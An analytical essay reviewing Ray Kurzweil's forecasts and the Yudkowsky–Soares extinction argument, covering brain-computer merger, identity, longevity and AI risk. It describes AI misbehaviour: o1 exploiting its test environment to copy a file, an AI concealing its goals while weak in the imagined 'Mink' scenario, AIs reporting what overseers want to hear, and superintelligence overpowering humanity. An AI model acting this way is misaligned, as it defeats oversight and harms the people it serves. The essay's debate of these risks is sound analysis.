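The most thorough independent assessment came from LessWrong, where the researcher Stuart Armstrong organized volunteers to check predictions from Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *Halfway to the Singularity* summarizes the results. In late 2012 the volunteers judged 42 per cent of 172 predictions for 2009 true and 46 per cent false, and found the rest too vague to assess. In 2020 they judged 24 per cent of 105 predictions for 2019 true and 67 per cent false. Excluding the undecided predictions, Kurzweil was right on 48 per cent at ten years and 26 per cent at twenty.

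These scores are better than they look, because many of the predictions were specific. For example, Kurzweil predicted that most people would buy music, games and software without buying a physical object, and that computer memories with spinning disks would be disappearing. Some of his predictions for 2009 that had failed by 2012 had also come true by 2020. He tends to predict the direction of technology correctly but expect changes too early.

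*Halfway to the Singularity* also finds that Kurzweil is not especially good at judging whether people will accept a new technology. This casts more doubt on his forecast for 2045 than on the one for 2029. Developers can build human-level AI whether or not the public wants it, but the merger would require hundreds of millions of people to choose to put machines in their heads.

### From the capillaries to the cloud

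Kurzweil expects the merger to happen in several steps, each depending on the one before. First, AI passes human level and helps engineers design brain interfaces that they couldn't design alone. Then, in the 2030s, they produce nanobots that enter the brain without surgery through its capillaries, the smallest blood vessels.

In Kurzweil's forecast, nanobots inside the brain would connect to the neocortex, the outer layer that handles language, planning and abstract thought. The neocortex works in a hierarchy, with lower levels that process simple patterns, such as the edges of a shape, and higher levels that process ideas. Kurzweil wants the nanobots to link the top levels wirelessly to simulated neurons in remote data centres, which would act as further levels above the natural ones. He compares this to the growth of the neocortex about two million years ago, which gave our ancestors'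 brains room for new kinds of thought. The simulated levels could keep growing because, unlike the natural neocortex, they would not have to fit inside a skull.

Kurzweil says the artificial part would at first have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and millions of times by 2045. He divides the history of the universe into six stages. The first four are physics, life, brains and human technology, and the fifth is the merger of humans with AI. In the sixth, human intelligence spreads through space and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows.

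Because only the top of the hierarchy needs a connection, the link could be fairly small. *Halfway to the Singularity*, citing the book, puts it at a few million to a few tens of millions of channels. That is far fewer than the brain's tens of billions of neurons, which makes the plan more plausible as engineering. Kurzweil says neurons work at several hundred cycles per second. At 300 signals per second, ten million channels would carry three billion signals a second, while the brain, by his estimate, performs 10¹⁴ operations in the same time and the computers in the cloud would perform 10²⁰. Almost all the thinking would happen in the data centre and the brain would receive relatively little of the output, so it is unclear what the user would gain.

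*Will our children become cyborgs?* raises much the same doubt, asking when the presence of a human brain in the system would stop mattering, and suspects that even doubling a person's mental capacity is impossible. Kurzweil could reply that people are already unaware of most of what their own brains do and get only the results. But the parts of a brain grew up together, with an enormous number of connections between them. Someone with a cloud neocortex might feel like a much more intelligent person, or like the same person with a very good adviser. Kurzweil needs the first to be true, and the number of channels doesn't settle it. (Whether a merged person would be any safer from AI is a separate matter.)

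The same reviewer complains that Kurzweil covers the cerebellum too quickly, though it has three-quarters of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume, and doesn't discuss the limbic system, without which people can't make decisions. This isn't a serious problem for the merger, because both parts of the brain would stay in place and keep working. It is a much stronger objection to copying a whole mind into a computer.

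The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg* argues that brains and AI programs process information so differently that joining them might produce a jumble or damage the brain, like plugging an American appliance into a European socket. Engineers could try to make the AI imitate a brain, but Kurzweil admits that scientists have only a vague idea how human thinking works. The reviewer doubts that people will overcome this ignorance and their squeamishness by the late 2030s.

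Software can learn to translate between different systems without anyone understanding either, so the difference alone doesn't rule out a merger. But the software has to learn from examples. If a volunteer types while a machine records her brain activity, researchers know which key she pressed and can correct the software's guesses. Nobody has a comparable way to check guesses about a half-formed idea in the upper neocortex, or knows what pattern of signals would put a new idea there.

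Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* objects that Kurzweil treats technological progress as a straight line, when its history is full of diversions and dead ends. His computing graph includes one. The fastest machines hardly improved between 1978 and 1988, and the trend took another five or six years to recover. It could recover because any kind of computer can continue the graph as long as it is cheaper than the last. The merger, however, needs one particular device to work in the brain, so a dead end there would stop it.

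### Brain interfaces in 2026

On 2 September 2026, Kurzweil appeared at the Palo Alto, California, headquarters of Subsense, a four-year-old company that had just made him its adviser on products and vision. "Ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). He thinks the phone slows people's access to AI.

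Subsense wants people to inhale electrically charged nanoparticles, as they would a nasal spray for allergies. Once the particles reached the brain, magnetic coils in a cap would control them to stimulate neurons in chosen places or detect when neurons fire. The company has raised $27 million. It has done some experiments on mice but has not begun trials in people. The cap on display didn't work. Subsense hopes to sell a medical product first and a consumer product later. Oreskovic thinks any product is years away, if the technology ever leaves the laboratory.

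Like Kurzweil's nanobots, the particles would avoid surgery, but they are much simpler. They are not robots, they do no computing, and they can do nothing without the cap. Even if everything Subsense has announced succeeds, someone will still have to develop millions of separate two-way channels into the upper neocortex.

The brain-computer interfaces that people already use require surgery. Elon Musk's company Neuralink drills through the skull to implant electrodes, and had done so in roughly a dozen people by September 2026. Patients with spinal injuries can use the implants to control a computer by thought. This is wonderful for someone who can't move, but the implant is a substitute for a mouse. It carries intentions out of the brain and doesn't make anyone more intelligent.

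Researchers can now do some of this from outside the head. In the summer of 2026, a team from Meta and several European laboratories recorded the magnetic fields of people's brains as they typed, and software correctly identified 61 per cent of the words. The software learned from 90 hours of recordings and was still improving as the researchers added more. *The mind becomes readable*, by Amazon's chief technology officer Werner Vogels, reports this result and a good deal of new investment, including $252 million for Merge Labs, which hopes to reach the brain with ultrasound. Vogels expects non-invasive interfaces to be part of daily life by the end of the decade, starting with simple commands. He hopes they will later help people recover lost memories and record ideas before they forget them.

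As explained earlier, typing is an easy case, and at 61 per cent accuracy a user would have to correct two words in every five. The scanner also only reads signals from the brain. Some implants do send signals inwards, and have restored a little vision to people who were losing their sight, but producing a patch of light is much simpler than transmitting a thought.

Vogels cites a 2024 YouGov survey in which one person in five, but only 11 per cent of Americans, would consider a brain implant. More would presumably accept a nasal spray. Kurzweil expects the link between brain and cloud to arrive in the 2030s, but in late 2026 the company he advises had not yet tested its first step on a human. His timetable is believable only if superhuman AI does most of the research very quickly. The 2045 date therefore depends on the 2029 date and on AI being able to speed up years of safety testing on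 people.

### Gradual replacement and the question of identity

Even if the technology works, Kurzweil still has to show that the person who comes out of the merger is the one who went in. He approaches this with a thought experiment in which engineers scan your brain and build an exact electronic duplicate, which he calls "You 2". You 2 has your memories and insists on being you, but you are still there, and you would refuse if somebody offered to kill you now that the copy was running. Most people conclude that You 2 is somebody else.

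Kurzweil also considers a case in which the engineers replace a small part of your brain with an electronic part that does the same job. You feel no different, and nobody would say you had died. They replace another part the following week, and carry on until nothing biological is left. If you survived every step, you are still alive at the end. Yet the finished brain is exactly like You 2, the electronic copy, which was not you. Kurzweil compares the puzzle to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one at a time until none of the originals remained.

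One possible answer is that identity depends on history as well as structure, so the gradual replacement is you because it developed continuously from you. Kurzweil has long held that a person is a pattern of information, which can persist while the matter carrying it changes, as it does in a living body. On this view, the merger is safer than a copy because it begins by adding to a brain that stays alive, and changes that brain gradually.

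The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks merging with AI could kill people without their noticing. In a passage reprinted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), she describes two dangers. Electronic parts might not support consciousness, in which case someone who replaced enough of her brain with them would keep talking and behaving normally but no longer be conscious. Even if the parts did support consciousness, radical enhancement could change a person so much that the one who remained "may not even be you".

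The first danger applies mainly to replacement. Someone who only adds a cloud neocortex keeps her biological one, and with it whatever makes her conscious now. The second applies fully to the merger, even if it is gradual. Kurzweil's argument that a thousand small steps preserve identity if each one does depends on identity being all or nothing. If survival is a matter of degree, the losses add up. An upgrade that kept 99 per cent of what makes you yourself would seem harmless, but a hundred of them would keep 37 per cent, and five hundred less than 1 per cent.

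Kurzweil's answer, printed next to Schneider's warning in Fortune, is that expanding how we think is what humans do: "That's the definition of humans." He has a point, since an adult of fifty has very little in common with the child she was at three, and nobody mourns the child. But the child's brain grew into the adult's, and most of it is still in use, whereas in Kurzweil's merger the original brain would end up doing about a millionth of the computation. Kurzweil also doesn't address Schneider's question of whether each human would survive, because he defends only the survival of humanity's character.

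Kurzweil has a still bolder hope, that AI will one day re-create his dead father. He has kept fifty boxes of his father's letters, music, bills and other papers, which the AI would combine with DNA from the grave and memories that nanobots collect from Kurzweil's own brain. *Machines of Loving Grace* opens with this plan. By the standard of gradual replacement, the result could not be his father, since only records would connect the two men. It would be a You 2 made from an incomplete scan, though it might greatly comfort Kurzweil.

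These puzzles raise the question of whether a machine can be conscious at all. Kurzweil doesn't claim that science can answer it, because no experiment can detect another being's inner experience. He argues that people should give machines the benefit of the doubt on moral grounds, and that an AI that passes the Turing test may deserve rights. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, whose praise appears on the cover of Kurzweil's book, disagrees. In the same Fortune feature, he says that AIs do not feel or experience anything and must remain that way. If he is right about machines of every kind, the new layers that Kurzweil wants to add to the neocortex would process information without experiencing anything.

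Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, criticizes the book for neglecting the ethical, social and existential dilemmas of such changes. Kurzweil devotes a chapter to personal identity, so he hasn't ignored the existential dilemmas, but the criticism seems stronger on the social ones. Nautilus asks who you are if part of your identity sits in the cloud. A more practical problem is that a merged person would do nearly all her thinking on computers owned by somebody else, who could raise the price, read the contents or switch them off.

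## 2024: Kurzweil on abundance, longer lives and the dangers of AI

A person merged with AI would depend on how the computers that did most of her thinking, and the people who ran them, behaved. Kurzweil expects both to behave well. He argues that technology has improved human life over the long run and that AI will speed up the improvement.

### The record of improvement

The longest chapter of Kurzweil's book, "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better", runs to 84 pages, about four times the length of "Peril". A review from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, cites his figures that the share of the world's people living in extreme poverty halved between 1998 and 2018, and that about 87 per cent of people can read, including 99 per cent in most developed countries. Kurzweil writes in his introduction that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about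 99.997 per cent, so a job that once cost $100,000 would now cost $3. His graphs also show long-term falls in working hours, violent crime and authoritarian government.

According to the Cato review, Kurzweil credits the law of accelerating returns with nearly all of this progress. The figures don't fit that explanation very well. The price of genome sequencing fell by a factor of about 33,000, faster than the price of computing, but poverty only halved in twenty years, a fall of 3.4 per cent a year. Cheap computers may have helped the poor, but trade, public health and better government presumably mattered more. Literacy can't grow exponentially for long, since it can't exceed 100 per cent.

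The Publishers Weekly reviewer thought Kurzweil's graphs "paper over" the possible harms of advanced technology, which he mentions mostly in passing. In the Spectator article *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, Honigmann (2024) accepted that literacy was up and deaths around birth were down, but pointed out that democracy, another of Kurzweil's examples, had been in retreat for two years.

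Kurzweil's argument would have a gap even if the record were perfect. Throughout the period his graphs cover, people were the most capable agents. They invented the tools, kept the ones that helped and could give up the ones that didn't, and the tools had no goals of their own. The graphs are therefore good evidence that AI will do good if people keep control of it, but almost no evidence that people will keep control.

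Suppose someone concludes from the graphs that life has a 95 per cent chance of going well if humans keep control, and suppose that losing control always ends badly. If *c* is the chance of keeping control, the chance of a good outcome is 0.95*c*. That is 86 per cent when *c* is 90 per cent and 19 per cent when *c* is 20 per cent. More graphs about literacy could raise the 0.95 slightly, but they wouldn't help anyone estimate *c*.

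In *Appendix L*, Michael Bess makes a historian's objection to Kurzweil's earlier work. He argues that it treats the cosmos as developing towards a particular goal, as an acorn grows into an oak, and he traces this idea to thinkers such as Hegel. Bess thinks that history probably has no such destination, and that every exponential trend in the real world eventually exhausts or disrupts itself. Kurzweil has an answer for computing hardware, where new technologies have repeatedly taken over from old ones, but he has no comparable series to point to for human welfare.

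### Work and basic income

Kurzweil cites a 2023 report from the consultancy McKinsey, which found that people in developed economies spend 63 per cent of their working time on tasks that existing technology could automate. Half of that time is more than twelve hours of a forty-hour week. Kurzweil thinks companies could automate that much by 2030 if they adopt AI quickly, while McKinsey did not expect this until 2045.

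Kurzweil accepts that many workers will lose their jobs and won't be able to retrain in time. He expects AI to create new occupations, as earlier inventions did, and to make society rich enough to support people who can't move into them, including through a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone). He also concedes that a payment can't replace the sense of purpose people get from work.

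This is economically plausible. A basic income worth 30 per cent of average income costs 30 per cent of national income, which is a huge tax bill. If AI doubles output and the payment stays the same, the cost falls to 15 per cent. But if most of the extra output goes to the owners of data centres, governments have to be able to tax it, and the owners will have the money and a motive to resist.

Kurzweil calls the idea that wealthy elites would hoard the new abundance "grounded in a misunderstanding", and Honigmann asks whether he has ever met any of them. Kurzweil has a point about goods that become cheap to copy, because a company makes more money by selling software to a billion people than by keeping it for a few. His argument doesn't apply to land or political influence, which stay scarce however much the machines produce.

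Honigmann's main complaint is that Kurzweil "is a master of all sciences except politics". He thinks every technology in the book will create losers faster than it improves society as a whole, and that political systems have not become better at coping with this. Kurzweil can dismiss the effect on jobs by taking a long view, but that view spans more time than anyone lives. The Cato reviewer, who shares much of Kurzweil's enthusiasm for innovation, also worries about social stability during the transition. They have good reason to worry, because Kurzweil expects a change within about six years that McKinsey spread over more than twenty.

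### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil hopes the people who live through this transition will have very long lives. Medicine reaches what he calls longevity escape velocity when it adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes.

Suppose a woman can expect to live another 20 years. If medical progress adds four months to her life expectancy each year, her remaining time falls by only eight months a year, and she lives about 30 more years. If it adds twelve months, her remaining life expectancy stays at 20 years for as long as that progress continues. Honigmann describes the same reasoning with larger numbers. If people who are 100 in the next decade can live to 150, researchers have another fifty years to work out how to keep them alive to 200.

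Kurzweil expects medicine to extend lives in several steps. Software already finds promising drug candidates in hours instead of years. Next, researchers would simulate increasingly large parts of the body, so that they could test treatments on a computer and tackle diseases too complex for today's medicine. On a podcast in January 2026, Kurzweil said that researchers could already simulate millions of chemical tests in a weekend and would be able to model biology as a whole within about five years. After that, nanorobots in the body would repair organs and adjust the levels of substances in the blood.

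His dates for escape velocity vary a little. On the podcast StarTalk, he gave 2029 for people who keep in touch with the technology. According to LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent talks, he said at a conference in Barcelona in March 2025 that he expected it by around 2032, when he will be 84.

An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. To keep a person's risk constant as she gets older, medicine would have to cut death rates at all ages by half every eight years, or about 8 per cent a year. In rich countries, death rates have usually fallen at a small fraction of that pace.

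Simulation could speed up the search for treatments, but researchers can trust a simulation of ageing only after checking it against people who have aged. It may take decades to show that a drug slows ageing in 60-year-olds, and harmful side effects may take as long to appear. The Publishers Weekly reviewer similarly complained that Kurzweil predicts medical nanorobots without much detail on the science needed to build them.

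Escape velocity also falls well short of immortality. According to the Hungarian news site ma.hu (2026), Kurzweil himself says that people would still die from accidents and other external causes. Someone whose risk of death stays at 5 per cent a year always has a life expectancy of about 20 more years, with an even chance of dying within 14.

### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and nanobots

In "Peril", Kurzweil discusses nuclear war, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI. For the first three he treats AI mainly as part of the defence.

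When Kurzweil wrote the book, the world had about 9,440 active nuclear warheads, down 85 per cent from 64,449 in 1986. He thinks AI could improve the systems that command them and reduce the risk that a faulty sensor starts a war. The Cato reviewer objects that he ignores the possibility of AI launching the weapons itself. That isn't quite fair, because *The Promise and Peril of AI* (Kurzweil, 2024), an article adapted from the book, asks how much discretion an AI should have if its operators order it to stop an incoming nuclear attack. An AI general enough to do that could also help its operators to attack. Kurzweil raises this problem clearly but doesn't solve it.

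Kurzweil proposes a rapid response system for engineered pathogens. Laboratories would sequence a new virus in about a day, and AI would then help design vaccines and other countermeasures quickly. This would be valuable, but sequencing and design are only the first steps. If cases double every five days, a thousand cases become a billion in a hundred days. A vaccine designed in the first week helps only if its makers can test, produce and deliver it before most of that growth happens. The research also carries some danger, since a virus can escape even from a careful laboratory.

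The main fear about nanotechnology is "grey goo", nanobots that copy themselves out of control and consume living things for raw material. Kurzweil wants to defend against it with a nanotechnological "immune system", sometimes called blue goo, of nanobots that hunt down the dangerous ones. The Cato reviewer considers grey goo an unlikely cause of extinction, but says the defensive nanobots would have to be in place worldwide before it began to spread.

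For example, if grey goo and the defenders both double every hour, but the defenders start ten hours late, they will be outnumbered a thousand to one and will never catch up. But defenders that can copy themselves are dangerous too, because a design fault or a hostile programmer could turn them into grey goo. In 2001 Kurzweil supported a ban on machines that could reproduce in the natural environment. A worldwide immune system would be hard to reconcile with that ban if it had to reproduce to work.

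### How Kurzweil divides the risk from AI

Kurzweil is much more specific about AI in 2024 than he was in 2005. He separates three kinds of danger. In misuse, the AI does what its operators want, which is to harm other people. In outer misalignment, the programmers mean well but give the AI a goal or instruction that leads to harm. In inner misalignment, the AI learns methods of reaching its goal that produce behaviour nobody wanted.

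Suppose a hospital tells an AI to reduce the number of recorded infections, and the AI persuades doctors to stop testing for them. This is outer misalignment, because the instruction was wrong. If the hospital trains a cleaning robot in rooms where the dirt is always on dark floors, and the robot learns to scrub dark floors instead of dirty ones, that is inner misalignment, since the robot learned the wrong goal from a sound instruction. Yudkowsky drew much the same distinction in 2008 between philosophical and technical failure.

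Most of Kurzweil's remedies concern misuse or general good practice. He praises the 2017 Asilomar principles, including that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm and that courts should be able to get an explanation a competent human can check. He sees both principles reflected in leading technology companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023 and in President Biden's executive order later that year.

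He then explains why such rules are not enough. Even if a Go program far better than any human explained its moves, the best player in the world wouldn't fully understand them. Similarly, he writes, people won't be able to follow most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, whatever explanations it gives. This is a large concession, because people who can't follow a decision will also struggle to judge whether it was good.

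Kurzweil describes "eliciting latent knowledge" as a promising technical remedy. This is research into getting an AI to report everything relevant it knows instead of what it thinks people want to hear. Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant. A broken gauge shows normal pressure, but the AI can work out from other readings that a tank is about to burst. Engineers trained the AI to answer questions by rewarding the answers they judged correct. Whenever the engineers knew the truth, an AI that reported its own knowledge would have given the same answers, and earned the same rewards, as one that reported what the engineers would believe. The training therefore did not favour the honest AI, even though the two would now give different answers about the tank.

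Kurzweil correctly sees that this problem will get worse as AI improves, but he doesn't describe a way to solve it. *AI futurist runs amok*, a review in Diplomatic Courier, complains that he discusses present obstacles and then jumps to an optimistic scenario in the far future. That complaint fits here better than almost anywhere else in the book. Kurzweil's timetable would give researchers only a few years to solve the problem.

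Kurzweil also says that the great powers have strong reasons to race for superintelligence because it could decide a war, and that the race makes them more likely to neglect alignment. He doubts that a ban on autonomous weapons would work, and asks whether readers would want their own side to obey one while an enemy sent AI-controlled war machines against them. By 2024, China was the only major military power to have endorsed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and it later said that it opposed using such weapons but not developing them.

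### Will AI share human values?

Kurzweil makes little effort to keep unenhanced people in control. He argues that by the late 2030s people will have merged with AI and most of their thinking will be non-biological, which will make "human control" hard to define. He would rather make AI systems safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing than rely on what he calls an unstable distinction between humans and AI. The New Republic's reviewer sees his whole career as an attempt to correct the view of AI as an outside threat.

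But redefining "human" doesn't remove the alignment problem. If the artificial part of someone's mind has the wrong goals, connecting it to her brain lets it influence her decisions.

Kurzweil argues that the market will push AI towards good values. People will build AI to solve real human problems, he says, and buyers will have to accept every step towards superintelligence, so developers have strong incentives to make it beneficial. He adds that AI is growing out of an economy in which people and machines already depend on each other, and concludes that it will reflect human values because "in an important sense it will *be* us".

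Buyers can only reward what they can see, so an AI that wants to help people and an AI that has learned that helpful behaviour keeps it in use will both sell well. Kurzweil himself describes a version of this problem when he explains why researchers need to elicit latent knowledge. Customers are less likely than researchers to tell such systems apart.

Markets also do a poor job of limiting harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn $10 billion by releasing a model with a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $5 billion, and its shareholders come out ahead. If the possible damage is human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. A product can also succeed while doing harm that falls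 short of catastrophe. The Cato reviewer's example is the social media algorithm, which favours stories about looming crises and pushes good news to the bottom of the page.

Kurzweil doesn't answer these objections directly. He calls the market argument "hopeful" but, as in 2005 and 2014, relies most on improving human governance and social institutions. Better institutions could make companies pay for the risks they impose on others, but people would still need to work out how to align a machine.

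He also wants the powers of AI to be "broadly distributed", so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. This would help prevent a dictator or a single company from controlling everything, but it would make misuse harder to stop. If a million people each have an AI that can design a pandemic, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it that way in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is 63 per cent. Kurzweil replies that AI will also radically improve people's ability to deal with such threats, but that is enough only if defenders can work as fast as attackers.

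After all this he recommends being "cautiously optimistic". Besides better defences, he cites the decline in violence, as he did in 2014, and the fact that nuclear war has not happened. He writes that humanity "found the wisdom to refrain from using these terrible weapons". (The United States had used two of them less than three years before he was born.)

The decades without nuclear war are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence of wisdom than Kurzweil suggests, because part of humanity's success may have been luck. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of reaching 2024 without one. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war within a century is 63 per cent.

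### Regulation and the calls to slow down

Kurzweil supports regulation in principle. He welcomed the European Union's AI Act, a United Nations resolution on trustworthy AI and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries pledged to prioritize safe AI development. He expects early rules to contain mistakes, and thinks the important question is how fast policymakers learn from them. The Cato reviewer calls his attitude "permissionless", meaning that inventors should not need approval in advance, and worries that it is naive. The reviewer also thinks Kurzweil overlooks the danger of governments using AI to spy on and censor their own citizens. Kurzweil needs to answer this objection because he relies on human institutions to keep AI safe.

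Kurzweil supports regulating AI but not halting its development. A year after declining to sign the pause letter, he wrote that it is "very difficult to usefully restrict development of any fundamental AI capability" because the idea of general intelligence is so broad. He also wrote that there is a moral imperative to realize the promise of the new technologies while reducing their dangers.

He has said little in public since then that changes this position. In the January 2026 podcast, he said there was some chance of things going wrong but that he expected AI to be beneficial. On 4 May 2026, he was due to appear at a private event at MIT with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with him. Diamandis's invitation, *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*, published by Metatrends, listed alignment and longevity among the topics.

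In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told CBS News (2026) that the exponential growth of AI was a warning sign "that we need to slow down". Goertzel (2026) reported in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei's call for laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, supported it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

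Kurzweil does not appear to have responded publicly. He appeared at the brain-interface company Subsense ten days before Amodei published his essay. Later coverage, such as ma.hu's article of 24 September and Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* in October, repeats his dates for human-level AI and the merger but includes no comment from him on slowing down.

Two of Kurzweil's reasons for rejecting the 2023 pause would be weaker against a slowdown that the leading laboratories wanted. The laboratories could agree on what to measure, and those that slowed down would not fall behind others that did the same. Competition between countries and the drawbacks of delay would remain.

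Kurzweil's longevity forecast implies that delaying AI could lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If delaying AI by a year also delayed longevity escape velocity by a year, and medicine could otherwise have saved all of those people, the delay would lead to 60 million deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than three-quarters of a percentage point.

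## 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

How much a delay is worth depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is close to 100 per cent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that MIRI puts the probability at 95 to 99 per cent.

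They are not worried about any AI that exists today, and they spend little time on dates. They expect somebody to build a superintelligence eventually because companies are trying to, because AI could automate AI research, and because no law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones. From there the argument has six steps:

1. Developers grow an AI by training it, and do not design what goes on inside it.
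2. Training an AI to succeed also trains it to want things.
3. It will not want the things its developers were training it to want.
4. Almost anything it does want will be easier to get without people.
5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
6. Developers have to succeed the first time, because nobody would survive a failure.

The first step is close to a plain fact about today's models. If each of the other five has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that everyone dies is 59 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, each needs a probability of about 99 per cent. Someone who thinks each is 75 per cent likely ends up at 24 per cent, and Alexander puts his own estimate somewhere below 25. So a reader can find every step plausible and still disagree strongly with the book's title. (A 24 per cent chance of extinction would still be the most urgent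 problem in the world.)

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

### Growing a mind that wants things

Nobody can read most of what a model's weights encode, so Yudkowsky and Soares compare developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't read its character from its DNA.

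This makes faults hard to repair. In July 2025, after Elon Musk's company xAI told its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate, Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In ordinary software, a programmer could look for the lines that caused this. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* reports that Musk adjusted Grok's instructions without success and complained that the problem was in the underlying model.

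Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion has much to do with how developers build an AI. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AIs by hand, and he still thought the AIs would end up with alien values, because their values would change drastically as they rapidly improved themselves. Collier adds that training may even help, since language models learn from human writing and absorb human values and ways of thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think imitation works like this, and write in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the book's website, that "a predictor of birds does not become a bird."

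Collier is right that not knowing how an AI works is no reason to expect it to have bad goals. Parents can't read DNA, and most children turn out to be decent people, though children all inherit a human brain and an AI doesn't. The ignorance matters because it stops developers from finding out which goals they have produced. Yudkowsky and Soares need separate arguments that the AI will have goals and that those goals will be bad.

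Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess program Stockfish as an example. They say it "wants" to win, meaning only that it behaves that way: it defends its pieces, lays traps and exploits its opponent's mistakes. They argue that training rewards whatever leads to success, and persistence usually does, so "if [a mind] is being trained to succeed, it is being trained to want".

In a more recent example, from 2024, OpenAI tested its o1 model's hacking skills by asking it to break into computers and retrieve a hidden file. One of the computers had failed to start, which should have made the task impossible. But o1 searched the test environment, found a way into the software running the test, and used it to copy the file.

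This is good evidence that training for success produces persistence within a task, but weaker evidence that an AI will have goals that outlast the task. Stockfish has never tried to get a faster computer, though it would play better on one. An AI might similarly have the goal of finishing each job and no goals in between. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that businesses are already trying to build agents that pursue goals more independently, because such agents could be useful and profitable. This is convincing, since an agent that runs a company's supply chain for a year needs a goal that lasts a year, and plenty of customers would pay for one.

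### Ice cream and a chatbot called Mink

Natural selection favoured people who had children and kept them alive. It did this through hunger, lust, a desire for status and many other drives, which together worked well enough on the savannah. Then people invented ice cream and birth control. They now pursue things as different as Buddhist enlightenment and a career in Hollywood, and hardly anyone tries to have as many children as possible.

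Yudkowsky and Soares think training an AI works the same way. Developers reward certain behaviour and get a mixture of drives that happened to produce that behaviour during training. Once the AI is powerful enough to have new options, it acts on those drives even when they lead to behaviour the developers didn't reward.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages, and forces them to chat all day and say how delightful it is. The second version adds one small complication: Mink prefers artificial partners to real ones, so it kills everyone and builds some. In the third, certain strings of nonsense trigger Mink's sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation, as opioids can affect people more strongly than ordinary pleasures, so its artificial partners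 send it nonsense forever. In the fourth, Mink likes its partners to be angry. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real AI to have many complications, large and small. They think it would hide all of them while it was weak, because saying that it wanted good conversations with people would keep its developers happy.

The version with the cages involves outer misalignment, which better makers could have avoided by choosing a better goal. The other versions are more worrying because they involve inner misalignment, which a better goal wouldn't prevent.

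Several critics reject the comparison with evolution. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals. Kraus points out that no engineer was there to pause evolution, check its progress and devise tests. A breeder also selects for the same aim over generations, while natural selection favored whatever worked at the time. If people bred intelligent animals for friendliness and obedience, and kept testing them, the animals would probably turn out that way.

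Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ, but think some of the differences make matters worse. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* argues that love and friendship arose because early humans lived in groups where they had to cooperate, compete and find mates, whereas current AIs solve artificial problems and imitate text. Other critics say that evolution didn't fail so badly, since a lot of people still want children. *A lot of people want kids* replies that people may one day be able to have children without DNA, and that an AI attached just as loosely to friendliness would eventually invent an equally hollow substitute for it.

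Breeding seems the closer comparison, and it supports a milder conclusion. People bred sheepdogs to herd sheep and got dogs that also try to herd children, which nobody wanted but which is usually harmless. By analogy, developers should expect surprises in any AI they train, but not necessarily fatal ones. The analogy doesn't help with an AI more intelligent than its developers, because no breeder has ever bred an animal more intelligent than people.

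### Why the AI would have no use for people

Yudkowsky and Soares think that if a superintelligence ends up with goals nobody chose, a world full of flourishing people is very unlikely to be the best way to achieve them. An AI would be no more likely to create such a world by accident than people would be to build every house with a prime number of stones by accident.

They say they could have ended the chapter there, a remark that annoyed Collier, but they go on to answer several objections. These are that an AI might find people useful, trade with them, keep them as pets, or not care enough to kill them. Most are easy to answer, since a superintelligence could build better workers and better pets.

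The hope that an AI might care about people a little is harder to dismiss. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that spread through the solar system could leave people that share and lose almost nothing, so even a very slight concern for them might be enough. Many people care a little about animals that have no power over them. (This has not worked out well for cows, but people eat cows, and an AI would have no such use for people.)

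In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that niceness does not lie along a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time may still have no intention of giving humanity any share of the future. Preferences that are only slightly human could also lead to something horrible, as Mink's love of conversation did. Early on, an AI that spared people could lose far more than a little sunlight, because they might build a rival superintelligence.

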